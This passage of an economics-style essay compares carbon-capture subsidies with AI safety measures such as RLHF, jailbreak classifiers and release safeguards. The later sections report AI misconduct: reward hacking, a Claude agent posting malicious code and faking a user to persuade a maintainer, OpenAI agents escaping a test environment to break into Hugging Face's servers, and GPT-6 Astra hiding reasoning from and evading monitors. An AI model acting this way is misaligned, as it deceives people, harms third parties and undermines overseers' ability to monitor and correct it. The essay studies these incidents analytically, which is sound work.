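| Subsidy | No carbon tax, ever | Carbon tax from 2070 | No carbon tax, ever, and only 600 GtC of fuel |
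|---|---|---|---|
| Capture only | Misses the budget | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Renewables only | 8.6 | 3.1 | 12.8 |
| Both | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The main weakness of carbon capture is that 5 percent of the carbon escapes, but this doesn't add up to much over a few decades. Capture subsidies also have the advantage of making coal more expensive, because they increase demand for it. Ordinary plants pay the higher price without receiving the subsidy, so for them it works like a carbon tax. The higher price also helps renewable power compete with coal. A renewable subsidy instead reduces demand for coal and makes it cheaper, so the government has to raise the subsidy further to keep ordinary plants from burning more of it.

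The effect is strongest when fuel is scarce. The working paper that Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann (2012) published under the same title proves that a capture subsidy can be exactly as good as a carbon tax if four conditions hold:

- the emissions budget is tight enough to matter
- companies would eventually use all the fuel even under the best policy
- capture catches everything
- nothing leaks from storage

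Under those conditions the total amount of fuel is fixed, and policy can only affect when companies burn it and how much of it goes through capture plants. Paying $100 for each tonne captured then changes their choice as much as charging $100 for each tonne released. The owners of the fuel are much better off with the subsidy, but the effect on the climate is the same.

In H = Q × h, scarce fuel limits Q, the volume of use, so extra use can't undo a subsidy's reduction in h in the long run. When fuel is plentiful, that limit disappears, and the subsidy leads companies to mine coal that they would have left in the ground under a tax. AI has no equivalent of a finite fuel stock. The supply of advanced chips limits AI use in a given year, but manufacturers can build more factories if demand rises.

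Expectations about the future can also favour capture. Kalkuhl and colleagues cite a two-period model by Hoel and Jensen in which making renewable energy cheaper in the long run can raise total emissions, while doing the same for capture always lowers them. A coal owner who expects cheap solar power in 20 years has a reason to sell coal now, while there are still buyers, but an owner who expects cheap capture can wait to sell.

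However, the case for carbon capture as a stopgap in electricity is weaker today than it was in 2014. Kalkuhl and colleagues assumed that renewable power would cost 9 cents per kilowatt-hour once the industry had learnt to make it cheaply. At 6 cents, the renewable subsidy becomes the cheaper stopgap in every case except the one with only 600 GtC of fuel. New wind and solar farms in many countries already produce power for less than 6 cents, excluding the cost of storing it. The renewable subsidy is also slightly cheaper if 0.1 percent of the stored carbon leaks each year, rather than the 0.01 percent assumed in the main results.

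One advantage of subsidising carbon capture rather than renewables is that emissions are much less sensitive to errors in the subsidy. A renewable subsidy that is 2 percent too low raises cumulative emissions by 8 percent, because companies build less, so they learn less and then build even less.

The politics are harder to judge. An ideal carbon tax would cut the profits of fossil-fuel owners to about a fifth of what they would earn with no climate policy, whereas a large capture subsidy can raise profits above the no-policy level. This makes the subsidy easier to pass. It also leaves a richer fossil-fuel industry with newer plants to protect, and Kalkuhl and colleagues warn that the carbon tax might then be harder to introduce. Their model leaves out this risk, which could turn a stopgap subsidy into a lasting one.

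### How much extra use capture can absorb

On the break-even rule, capture at its best has an enormous margin. Take the emissions from one unit of ordinary coal power as 1. A plant with capture burns 1.2 times as much fuel and releases 5 percent of the carbon, so its emissions are

0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06

or 6 percent of the original level. Use would have to grow by a factor of 1/0.06, or about 17, before emissions got back to where they started. No plausible subsidy would make people use 17 times as much coal power.

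The margin shrinks quickly if some plants lack capture equipment. If only half of fossil power comes from plants with capture, average emissions per unit are 0.53, and use can grow by only about 90 percent. A lower capture rate also shrinks the margin. At 75 percent capture, emissions per unit are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, and the margin is about 3.3-fold.

Even the 17-fold margin runs out if use never stops growing. The growth model of Acemoglu and colleagues doesn't include capture, but its equation for the environment gives the condition that capture would have to meet. Natural repair can never exceed δS̄ in one period, where S̄ is the quality of an undamaged environment. In the long run, the damage from dirty output (ξ per unit) therefore has to stay within that limit:

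ξD ≤ δS̄

If dirty output grows by a fraction g each period from a starting level of D₀, then after t periods the condition becomes

ξ ≤ δS̄ / (D₀(1 + g)^t)

The right-hand side shrinks by a factor of 1 + g every period, so as long as dirty output keeps growing, emissions per unit have to keep falling at least as fast. A single improvement only postpones the problem. If output grows at 2 percent a year, growth cancels out a cut to 6 percent of the original emissions in about 140 years. After that, emissions per unit have to halve every 35 years, which means raising the capture rate from 95 to 97.5 percent, then to 98.75 percent, and so on. The condition is stricter under a fixed carbon budget, where no damage is repaired naturally. Emissions per unit then have to fall faster than output grows, or total emissions will eventually pass any limit.

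Unlike the break-even rule, this condition also includes growth that would have happened without the subsidy. A capture subsidy could therefore be much better than no subsidy and still leave emissions rising.

This matters more for AI than for electricity because AI use can grow much faster. If AI use doubled every year, a 17-fold cut in risk per use would keep total harm below its starting level for only about four years.

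### Petra Nova

Capture equipment is easier to pay for if someone will buy the carbon dioxide, and the main buyers are oil companies. They pump it into old fields, where it loosens oil that would otherwise stay in the rock. Part of the carbon dioxide remains underground, and the companies reinject the rest after it comes up with the oil.

Petra Nova, at the W.A. Parish coal plant near Houston, was built around such a sale. Its owners, the power company NRG Energy and the oil company JX Nippon, first planned to treat exhaust equivalent to 60 megawatts of generating capacity. Simulations showed that this would supply too little carbon dioxide to bring up a worthwhile amount of oil from a field of any size, according to Petra Nova Parish Holdings' report to the US Department of Energy, *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020). The owners quadrupled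 the design to 240 megawatts. The department contributed $195 million towards an investment of about $1 billion.

The equipment worked, though less well than the plants in the model. It caught 92.4 percent of the carbon dioxide in the gas that passed through it, which was part of the exhaust from one of the plant's coal units. From 2017 to 2019 it collected 3.5 million tonnes, about 69 percent of what it would have collected by running at full capacity every day. It also needed its own gas-fired turbine for steam and power. Based on fuel figures from Petra Nova Parish Holdings, the turbine released an estimated quarter as much carbon dioxide as the project captured on a day at full capacity, although some of the turbine's electricity went to other customers.

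The oil field, West Ranch, had been in decline. NETL's *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Project* (2017), a fact sheet from the Energy Department's laboratory for fossil fuels, listed the field's output as roughly 500 barrels a day before the project and forecast 15,000 afterwards. Production from the injections peaked at 6,000 barrels a day and totaled more than 4.2 million barrels by the end of 2019.

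Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so those barrels account for about 1.8 million tonnes. According to Petra Nova's *West Ranch Oil Field CO2 Monitoring, Reporting and Verification (MRV) Plan* (2021), the field stored about 3.3 million tonnes over the same period. Emissions from the oil therefore offset up to 55 percent of the carbon dioxide stored. The true share is smaller, because some of the oil replaced oil that other companies would have sold.

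If output had reached the 15,000 barrels a day that NETL expected, burning the extra oil would have released about 2.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, compared with a maximum of 1.4 million tonnes captured. The project could therefore have increased total emissions even if the capture equipment worked as promised. In the same plan, Petra Nova gives oil production as the primary purpose of the injections and treats long-term storage as secondary.

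Coal power did not get cheaper, because nobody required the plant to capture its carbon and the coal unit could run without the equipment. The extra fossil fuel use came from oil. When capture stopped being profitable, the plant could keep burning coal, and the capture equipment stood idle for more than three years. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that NRG sold its half of the billion-dollar project to JX Nippon for $3.6 million, and that JX Nippon later restarted it. RBN Energy, a consultancy, attributes the restart to the new owner and higher oil prices.

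A legal requirement to capture carbon would have worked differently from a subsidy because the user of the fuel, not the taxpayer, pays for capture. Fossil energy therefore gets more expensive, and both Q and h fall. Kalkuhl and colleagues cite a model by Fischer and Salant in which requiring capture of a set share of emissions always reduces emissions, while badly set carbon taxes and renewable subsidies can fail to do so.

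### The US tax credit

In July 2025, Congress passed a tax law that ended the US credits early for wind and solar, which are substitutes for fossil fuels, and made the credit more generous for carbon capture, which is a complement to fossil fuels.

GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, sets out the tax credit's new terms. Companies that capture carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust can generally claim $85 a tonne, whatever they do with it, provided they meet rules on wages and apprenticeships. Those that capture it directly from the air get $180. The terms apply to equipment that enters service after 4 July 2025 and whose construction starts before 2033. Companies can claim the credit for 12 years.

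Previously, a company that used its carbon dioxide to produce oil received $60 a tonne, $25 less than one that only stored it. The lower rate made some sense as climate policy, because oil producers already earn money from the gas and the oil adds to emissions. Now that the rates are equal, a company near a suitable oil field can sell the gas and still get the full credit. American Oil & Gas Reporter's *45Q Tax Credit Parity Significantly Improves CO2 EOR Economics* (2025) cites the research firm Enverus's estimate that the change lowers a conventional project's break-even oil price from $28 to $16 a barrel. The Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon* predicts more oil production of this kind.

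Oil recovery was already the most common use for captured carbon. GAO counted 33 capture facilities operating in the United States in March 2026, most of them at plants and factories, and about half of those sent their carbon dioxide to oil fields. Imperial College London's *Extended 45Q Tax Credit in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill* groups the United States with China, which also relies on oil production to build its capture industry. Programmes in Britain and the rest of Europe focus on storage without oil or gas.

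The credit does require equipment at power plants to capture at least 75 percent of the facility's baseline emissions. At that capture rate, the 17-fold margin falls to about 3.3-fold, not counting any oil. The United States also has no national carbon tax, and in the model of Kalkuhl and colleagues, a capture subsidy without a carbon tax fails to keep emissions within the budget.

It is hard to establish whether the credit reduces emissions in practice. Congress has not assigned any agency to find out, and GAO recommends that it consider doing so. Companies that inject carbon dioxide to extract oil generally don't have to file a monitoring plan with the Environmental Protection Agency and can follow an industry standard instead. In September 2025 the agency proposed abolishing the reporting programme through which other companies file their plans. Claims for the credit more than tripled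 between 2019 and 2023, but the number of claims doesn't show how much extra oil or coal people burnt.

### Industries with no clean substitute

Carbon capture is easier to defend in cement than in electricity. Cement makers heat limestone until it gives off carbon dioxide, and most of a typical plant's emissions come from the rock rather than the fuel. Switching the kiln to solar power would not eliminate those emissions. Until builders have a comparable material at a similar price, the options are to capture the carbon, release it or build less.

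A subsidy for clean substitutes can do little in such an industry because few exist. A capture subsidy can cut emissions substantially, and it need not increase production. If it exactly covers the cost of the equipment, the price of cement stays the same and builders have no reason to buy more. Even an overgenerous subsidy would probably do little harm. If it led a cement plant to capture 90 percent of its emissions and sell 10 percent more cement, the plant's emissions would still fall by 89 percent.

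The same reasoning doesn't apply to every industry that claims to be hard to clean up. Some factories burn gas only for heat, and the French firms in Jo's study were fairly willing to replace fuel with electricity when prices changed. A capture subsidy could keep such factories on gas when they might otherwise have switched. The US credit subsidises all capture from exhaust gases at one rate, but it makes more sense to judge each process by whether a substitute exists.

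Most existing capacity is in the wrong place by that standard. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 commercial projects operating at the end of July 2026, able to capture 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with capacity for another 56 million tonnes under construction. Projects may capture less than their capacity, as Petra Nova's record suggests, but even 68 million tonnes is less than 0.2 percent of annual emissions from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* uses a narrower count by the International Energy Agency, which found 75 projects in February 2026. Almost all were at sites that extract or process fossil fuels.

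Cement plants with carbon capture are still rare. OGN's *Global CCS capacity set to quintuple by 2030, driven by policy momentum* describes Heidelberg Materials' plant in Brevik, Norway, as the largest of them.

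## Training with human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known alignment method, because it improved their product, whereas power companies rarely install carbon capture unless somebody pays them to. RLHF trains an AI model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed it as a first step towards controlling much more powerful systems, but it also made language models far more useful to ordinary people. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and people who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm.

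### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. It learns a great deal this way, but predicting web text is a different task from helping someone. If a user types a question, the most likely continuation on the web may be another question rather than an answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to do what users ask. OpenAI trained the new models, called InstructGPT, in three steps.

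In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and the model learnt to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, contractors ranked answers that the models had written, between four and nine for each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores should predict which of two answers, A and B, a contractor would prefer:

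P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if A leads by 1 point, and about 95 percent if A leads by 3 points. The reward model predicted contractors' choices correctly about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated these answers. The algorithm maximised the score minus a penalty:

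r − β log(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the imitation model from the first step assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. With natural logarithms, an answer that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of 2.3β. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. It will score some strange answers higher than any contractor would have, and an algorithm that optimizes strongly enough for high scores will find them.

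### Why safety researchers developed it

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains why he worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Nobody knows how to write a formula for everything people want. It is simpler to have people rate what a model does and train it to do more of what they rate highly. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. The first experiments, with simulated robots and Atari games, went better than expected, and the team moved on to language models.

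Christiano did not expect the simple version to be enough. People can't rate an action properly if they don't understand its consequences, and a capable system might behave well during training and turn against its users later. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Debate still trains models on human judgements, so researchers needed a working version of the basic method first.

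### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had not used for training. Most of the judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data. OpenAI had picked these contractors with a screening test, partly for their ability to spot harmful answers. A second group of judges, who had taken no part in the training, had similar preferences.

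The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model of the same size as GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

The safety results were more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it was no less biased. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

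InstructGPT also got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They removed much of it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the third step, without making the answers less popular with the contractors.

For most customers the alignment tax was therefore negative. They got answers they liked better from a model that could be a hundred times smaller and so much cheaper to run. The small model probably contained much less knowledge than the large one, but it was better at giving people what they asked for. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to the experiment, predicted that it would interest even people who cared only about capabilities.

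### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service on 30 November 2022. The company trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, but contractors also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

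Christiano published his defence of RLHF that same month. He argued that it had so far had little effect on AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix the most obvious problems. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He thought that holding it back would partly backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly when they realised their mistake.

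Critics replied in the comments under his post. One called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

#### What else changed

Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a newer base model. It was built on GPT-3.5, a series of models that OpenAI had trained on a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). OpenAI's announcement compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. Both models had gone through RLHF, so its presence alone can't explain the improvement, but the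 newer base model or the practice conversations might.

ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, while OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. Christiano thought this mattered much more than RLHF, because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter, who had tried conversing with one of the earlier models, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, so the interface can't have been the only reason for its success.

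#### How well imitation worked

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two models that OpenAI offered to developers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that the older model, text-davinci-002, was trained on human demonstrations and other models' highly rated answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with full RLHF and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. The models may also have differed in other ways, since OpenAI often updated its training data between versions.

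The InstructGPT experiment gives a somewhat larger effect. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations about 73 percent of the time.

Average preferences may miss what a company fears most, a chatbot that occasionally says something appalling. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some users. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took this as evidence that imitation was not good enough for a commercial product. Others blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. It could also search the web, which gave users new ways to provoke it. None of these commentators knew how Microsoft had trained it. Microsoft kept the chatbot online but limited the length of conversations.

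The answer also depends on what counts as alignment work. OpenAI's alignment team also made the imitation models in the InstructGPT experiment, and text-davinci-002 learnt partly from answers that people had rated. The commercial effect of RLHF looks modest compared with imitation, but much larger compared with a model given neither kind of training. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 85 percent of the time. The second comparison is more relevant to a general subsidy for alignment research, which would pay for both methods.

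#### How soon rivals adopted the method

The critic doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF soon, arguing that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only company besides OpenAI to have set it up, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. In fact, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind Sparrow, had started a team at OpenAI in 2018 that applied RLHF to language models. The method seems to have spread at first through the safety researchers who developed it.

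RLHF spread quickly after ChatGPT. Meta, for example, used it to train the Llama 2 chat models it released in July 2023. This suggests that companies would have adopted the method as soon as they saw its commercial value, as Christiano argued. But ChatGPT showed them that value, and without it they might have taken longer to notice. A popular chatbot would probably still have appeared without the safety researchers' work, but perhaps a year or so later.

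### What the extra speed might cost

The two sides' estimates were closer than their arguments suggest. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano found that plausible. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had cut one to four weeks from the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The critic thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely, partly because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI.

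The harm from losing a few weeks depends on how people would have used them. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Losing 16 weeks would then raise the chance by about 0.6 points, and losing one week by about 0.04 points. Even if RLHF were responsible for ChatGPT's entire effect, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by only as much as the lost time raised it.

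Christiano also thought that losing time in those early years did little harm, because few people were doing useful safety work then. The critic worried more about how many companies had joined the race. A count of weeks doesn't measure the number of companies, which matters a great deal if each developer adds its own chance of disaster, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

For everyday harms, the break-even rule gives a rough answer. InstructGPT cut the rate of invented information from 41 to 21 percent, so use could almost double before the total amount rose. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. If the same is true of its use, RLHF doubled use and left the total about the same:

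2 × 21/41 ≈ 1.02

If people would have used chatbots almost as much without RLHF, as Christiano's argument implies, the total fell by nearly half. The rate of toxic answers fell by only a quarter, so if use had doubled, their total would have risen by half. These figures hold only if ChatGPT improved as much as InstructGPT did, which nobody has established.

### Whether the early start helped safety

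Another commenter saw a problem with Christiano's defence. If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would also have arrived soon. In economists' terms, low additionality reduces the benefit of the work as well as the harm.

Christiano replied that timing still matters. His team developed RLHF before it had much commercial value, which let safety researchers start on harder problems sooner. By the time the method became valuable to companies, others would have developed it anyway. On this view, the best time to fund a safety method is well before it has commercial value.

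This is a good argument in principle, but the early start achieved less than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3. He considered this the best argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something else.

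RLHF still had some benefit for safety. Christiano argued that it made realistic examples of the failures that worry safety researchers, such as a model misleading the people who rate it, much easier to produce. It is hard to say how much this has reduced the risk from later systems.

### Nielsen's objection

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a broader case against relying on alignment research. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Nielsen argues that RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, governments and the media, and that ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build ASI with enormous amounts of capital. According to Nielsen, later alignment methods will have the same effect, because each makes a more powerful system acceptable as a product.

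Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks, including the risk that people lose control of AI, but thinks the greater danger is the power ASI would give whoever controls it. A perfectly obedient system could help a terrorist design a virus. A company can train its own models to refuse, but armies and criminals can train theirs differently or remove the restrictions from a model that anyone can download. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made such a model much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses.

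Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to sell their products. Nobody makes much money from stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, so too little of that work gets done. Nielsen recommends that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. A government could ask the same about a subsidy. It would have had little reason to subsidise RLHF after 2022, when companies were already paying for it.

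The argument is less convincing as a case against all alignment research. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much such research speeds up AI, and the estimates for ChatGPT range from one to 16 weeks. If there is a serious risk of losing control of ASI, a method that substantially reduced that risk would be worth using even if it sped up AI by a year. It is harder to say whether RLHF is such a method.

### Feedback training in 2026

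Developers still train models on human ratings, but AI models now do much of the grading. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. This provides some of the truth-checking that ChatGPT's original training lacked. It also creates new ways to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model can write a program that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

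In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two men called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They objected that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

As an example, Christiano cited a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on an agent powered by Anthropic's Claude. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The incident shows that extensive alignment training had not prevented such behaviour, but one incident can't show how common the behaviour is or whether feedback training caused it.

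Christiano also warned that models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to suit them (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If they do, tests may overstate how much a safety method reduces risk per use. The InstructGPT figures have a milder version of this weakness, since most of the judges were the people whose preferences the model was trained to satisfy.

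Christiano is much more worried about AI than his estimates of a few weeks might suggest. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

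## Safeguards and the decision to release a model

Feedback training made ChatGPT a better product, so OpenAI didn't need a rule requiring it to use the method. Filters and monitoring benefit most customers less. Someone with an ordinary question gains nothing from a filter that screens for requests about nerve gas, and the filter occasionally blocks harmless questions. By itself, such a safeguard should slightly reduce use of the model, just as carbon capture would reduce fossil fuel use if power companies had to pay for it themselves.

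A safeguard can greatly increase the use of a model if the developer would not have released the model without it, just as a filter can greatly increase the use of a coal plant if the law requires one. For AI models, the closest equivalent to such a law has mostly been the developers' own safety policies.

### How a safeguard becomes a condition of release

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and list the protections a model needs once it passes the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe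 harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The level above "High" is "Critical", which applies to models that could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models even during development. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out those safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

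A model below every threshold doesn't need these safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls the reasoning an inability argument: the model is safe enough because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Above a threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities to do harm. So under these policies a better safeguard may decide whether a model is released, but only if the model is above a threshold.

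The strength of the condition depends on who enforces it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, points out that the frameworks were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. At OpenAI, a group of the company's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

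### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework groups protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under level 2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Level 3 is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic prepared level 3 because it expected its next models to need it. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under level 3, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under level 2.

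The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give the company a chance to notice.

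Anthropic presented all this as a precaution. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed level 3, wanted practice with the protections before they became necessary, and might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. By that account, Anthropic would have released the model even without the safeguards.

The company's own policy makes this less clear. As Anthropic summarises it, a model needs the higher level if it passes the threshold or if the company has not yet established that it is far enough below. Anthropic had not established that for Opus 4, so without the classifiers it would have had to finish the tests before release or break its policy. The safeguards probably prevented a delay, but nobody outside the company knows how long it would have been.

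### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted better cyber safeguards before it offered models of this kind to everyone. It gave the model only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used programs, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. By October, when it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic was deploying cyber safeguards with its general-release models, such as Claude Fable 5.

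The complement argument predicts this order of events, with a restricted model first and a general release once the safeguard was available. But in those months defenders also had time to repair some of their software, and competitors' models got better at hacking, so keeping one model off the market protected people less than before. The general-release models may also have had different abilities from Mythos Preview. The safeguards were probably part of the reason for wider release, but we can't tell from this case how large a part they played.

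### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI left a fuller record of its decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That July, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved. OpenAI still paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

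OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. A model earns that rating if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were now good enough. The company released the model two days later.

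Only 27 days passed between the first public warning and the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release during this period to strengthen the protections. This is the best evidence so far that unfinished safeguards can delay a frontier model and that finishing them can end the delay. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard requirement was strict, because OpenAI appears to have written its own standard for Critical safeguards and judged that it met that standard within a few weeks.

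OpenAI gave the public a version of Astra that refuses nearly all requests for working attack code, and gave a small group of approved security teams a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, the public version completed 2.4 percent and Daybreak Blue completed 92 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In November the company announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model that it trained to stay within the limits that security researchers set. It is offering this model to more approved security teams.

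Splitting the product this way lowers h in H = Q × h, because most of the extra use comes from ordinary work such as programming, while few users get the most dangerous ability. If OpenAI had had to release all of Astra or none of it, the same extra use would have carried a much higher risk.

Ordinary use still has risks, since an agent may delete files or use a password without permission. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags accurately reflect how often each model misbehaves, use could roughly double before the total number of incidents rose. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When told to evade the monitors during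 certain sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

### What the classifiers cost

When a developer treats a safeguard as compulsory, the cost of running it becomes part of the model's price. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers published figures for a prototype of their classifiers. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

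By January 2026 Anthropic had reduced the extra computing to about 1 percent and the refusals to 0.05 percent of requests. Most of the saving came from screening in two stages. The first check uses very little computing, partly because it reads signals the model already produces internally. It looks at every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing.

For a developer that would never run the model without classifiers, this improvement cuts the computing for each answer by 18 percent (from 1.237 to 1.01). If computing were the developer's only cost, it passed on the whole saving, and η were 0.5, use would rise by roughly 10 percent. This increase is small compared with a twentyfold fall in successful jailbreaks, although jailbreak tests are only a rough guide to real harm. Cheaper classifiers are therefore unlikely to raise total harm by lowering the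 price of AI. They could have a much larger effect on whether a model is released at all.

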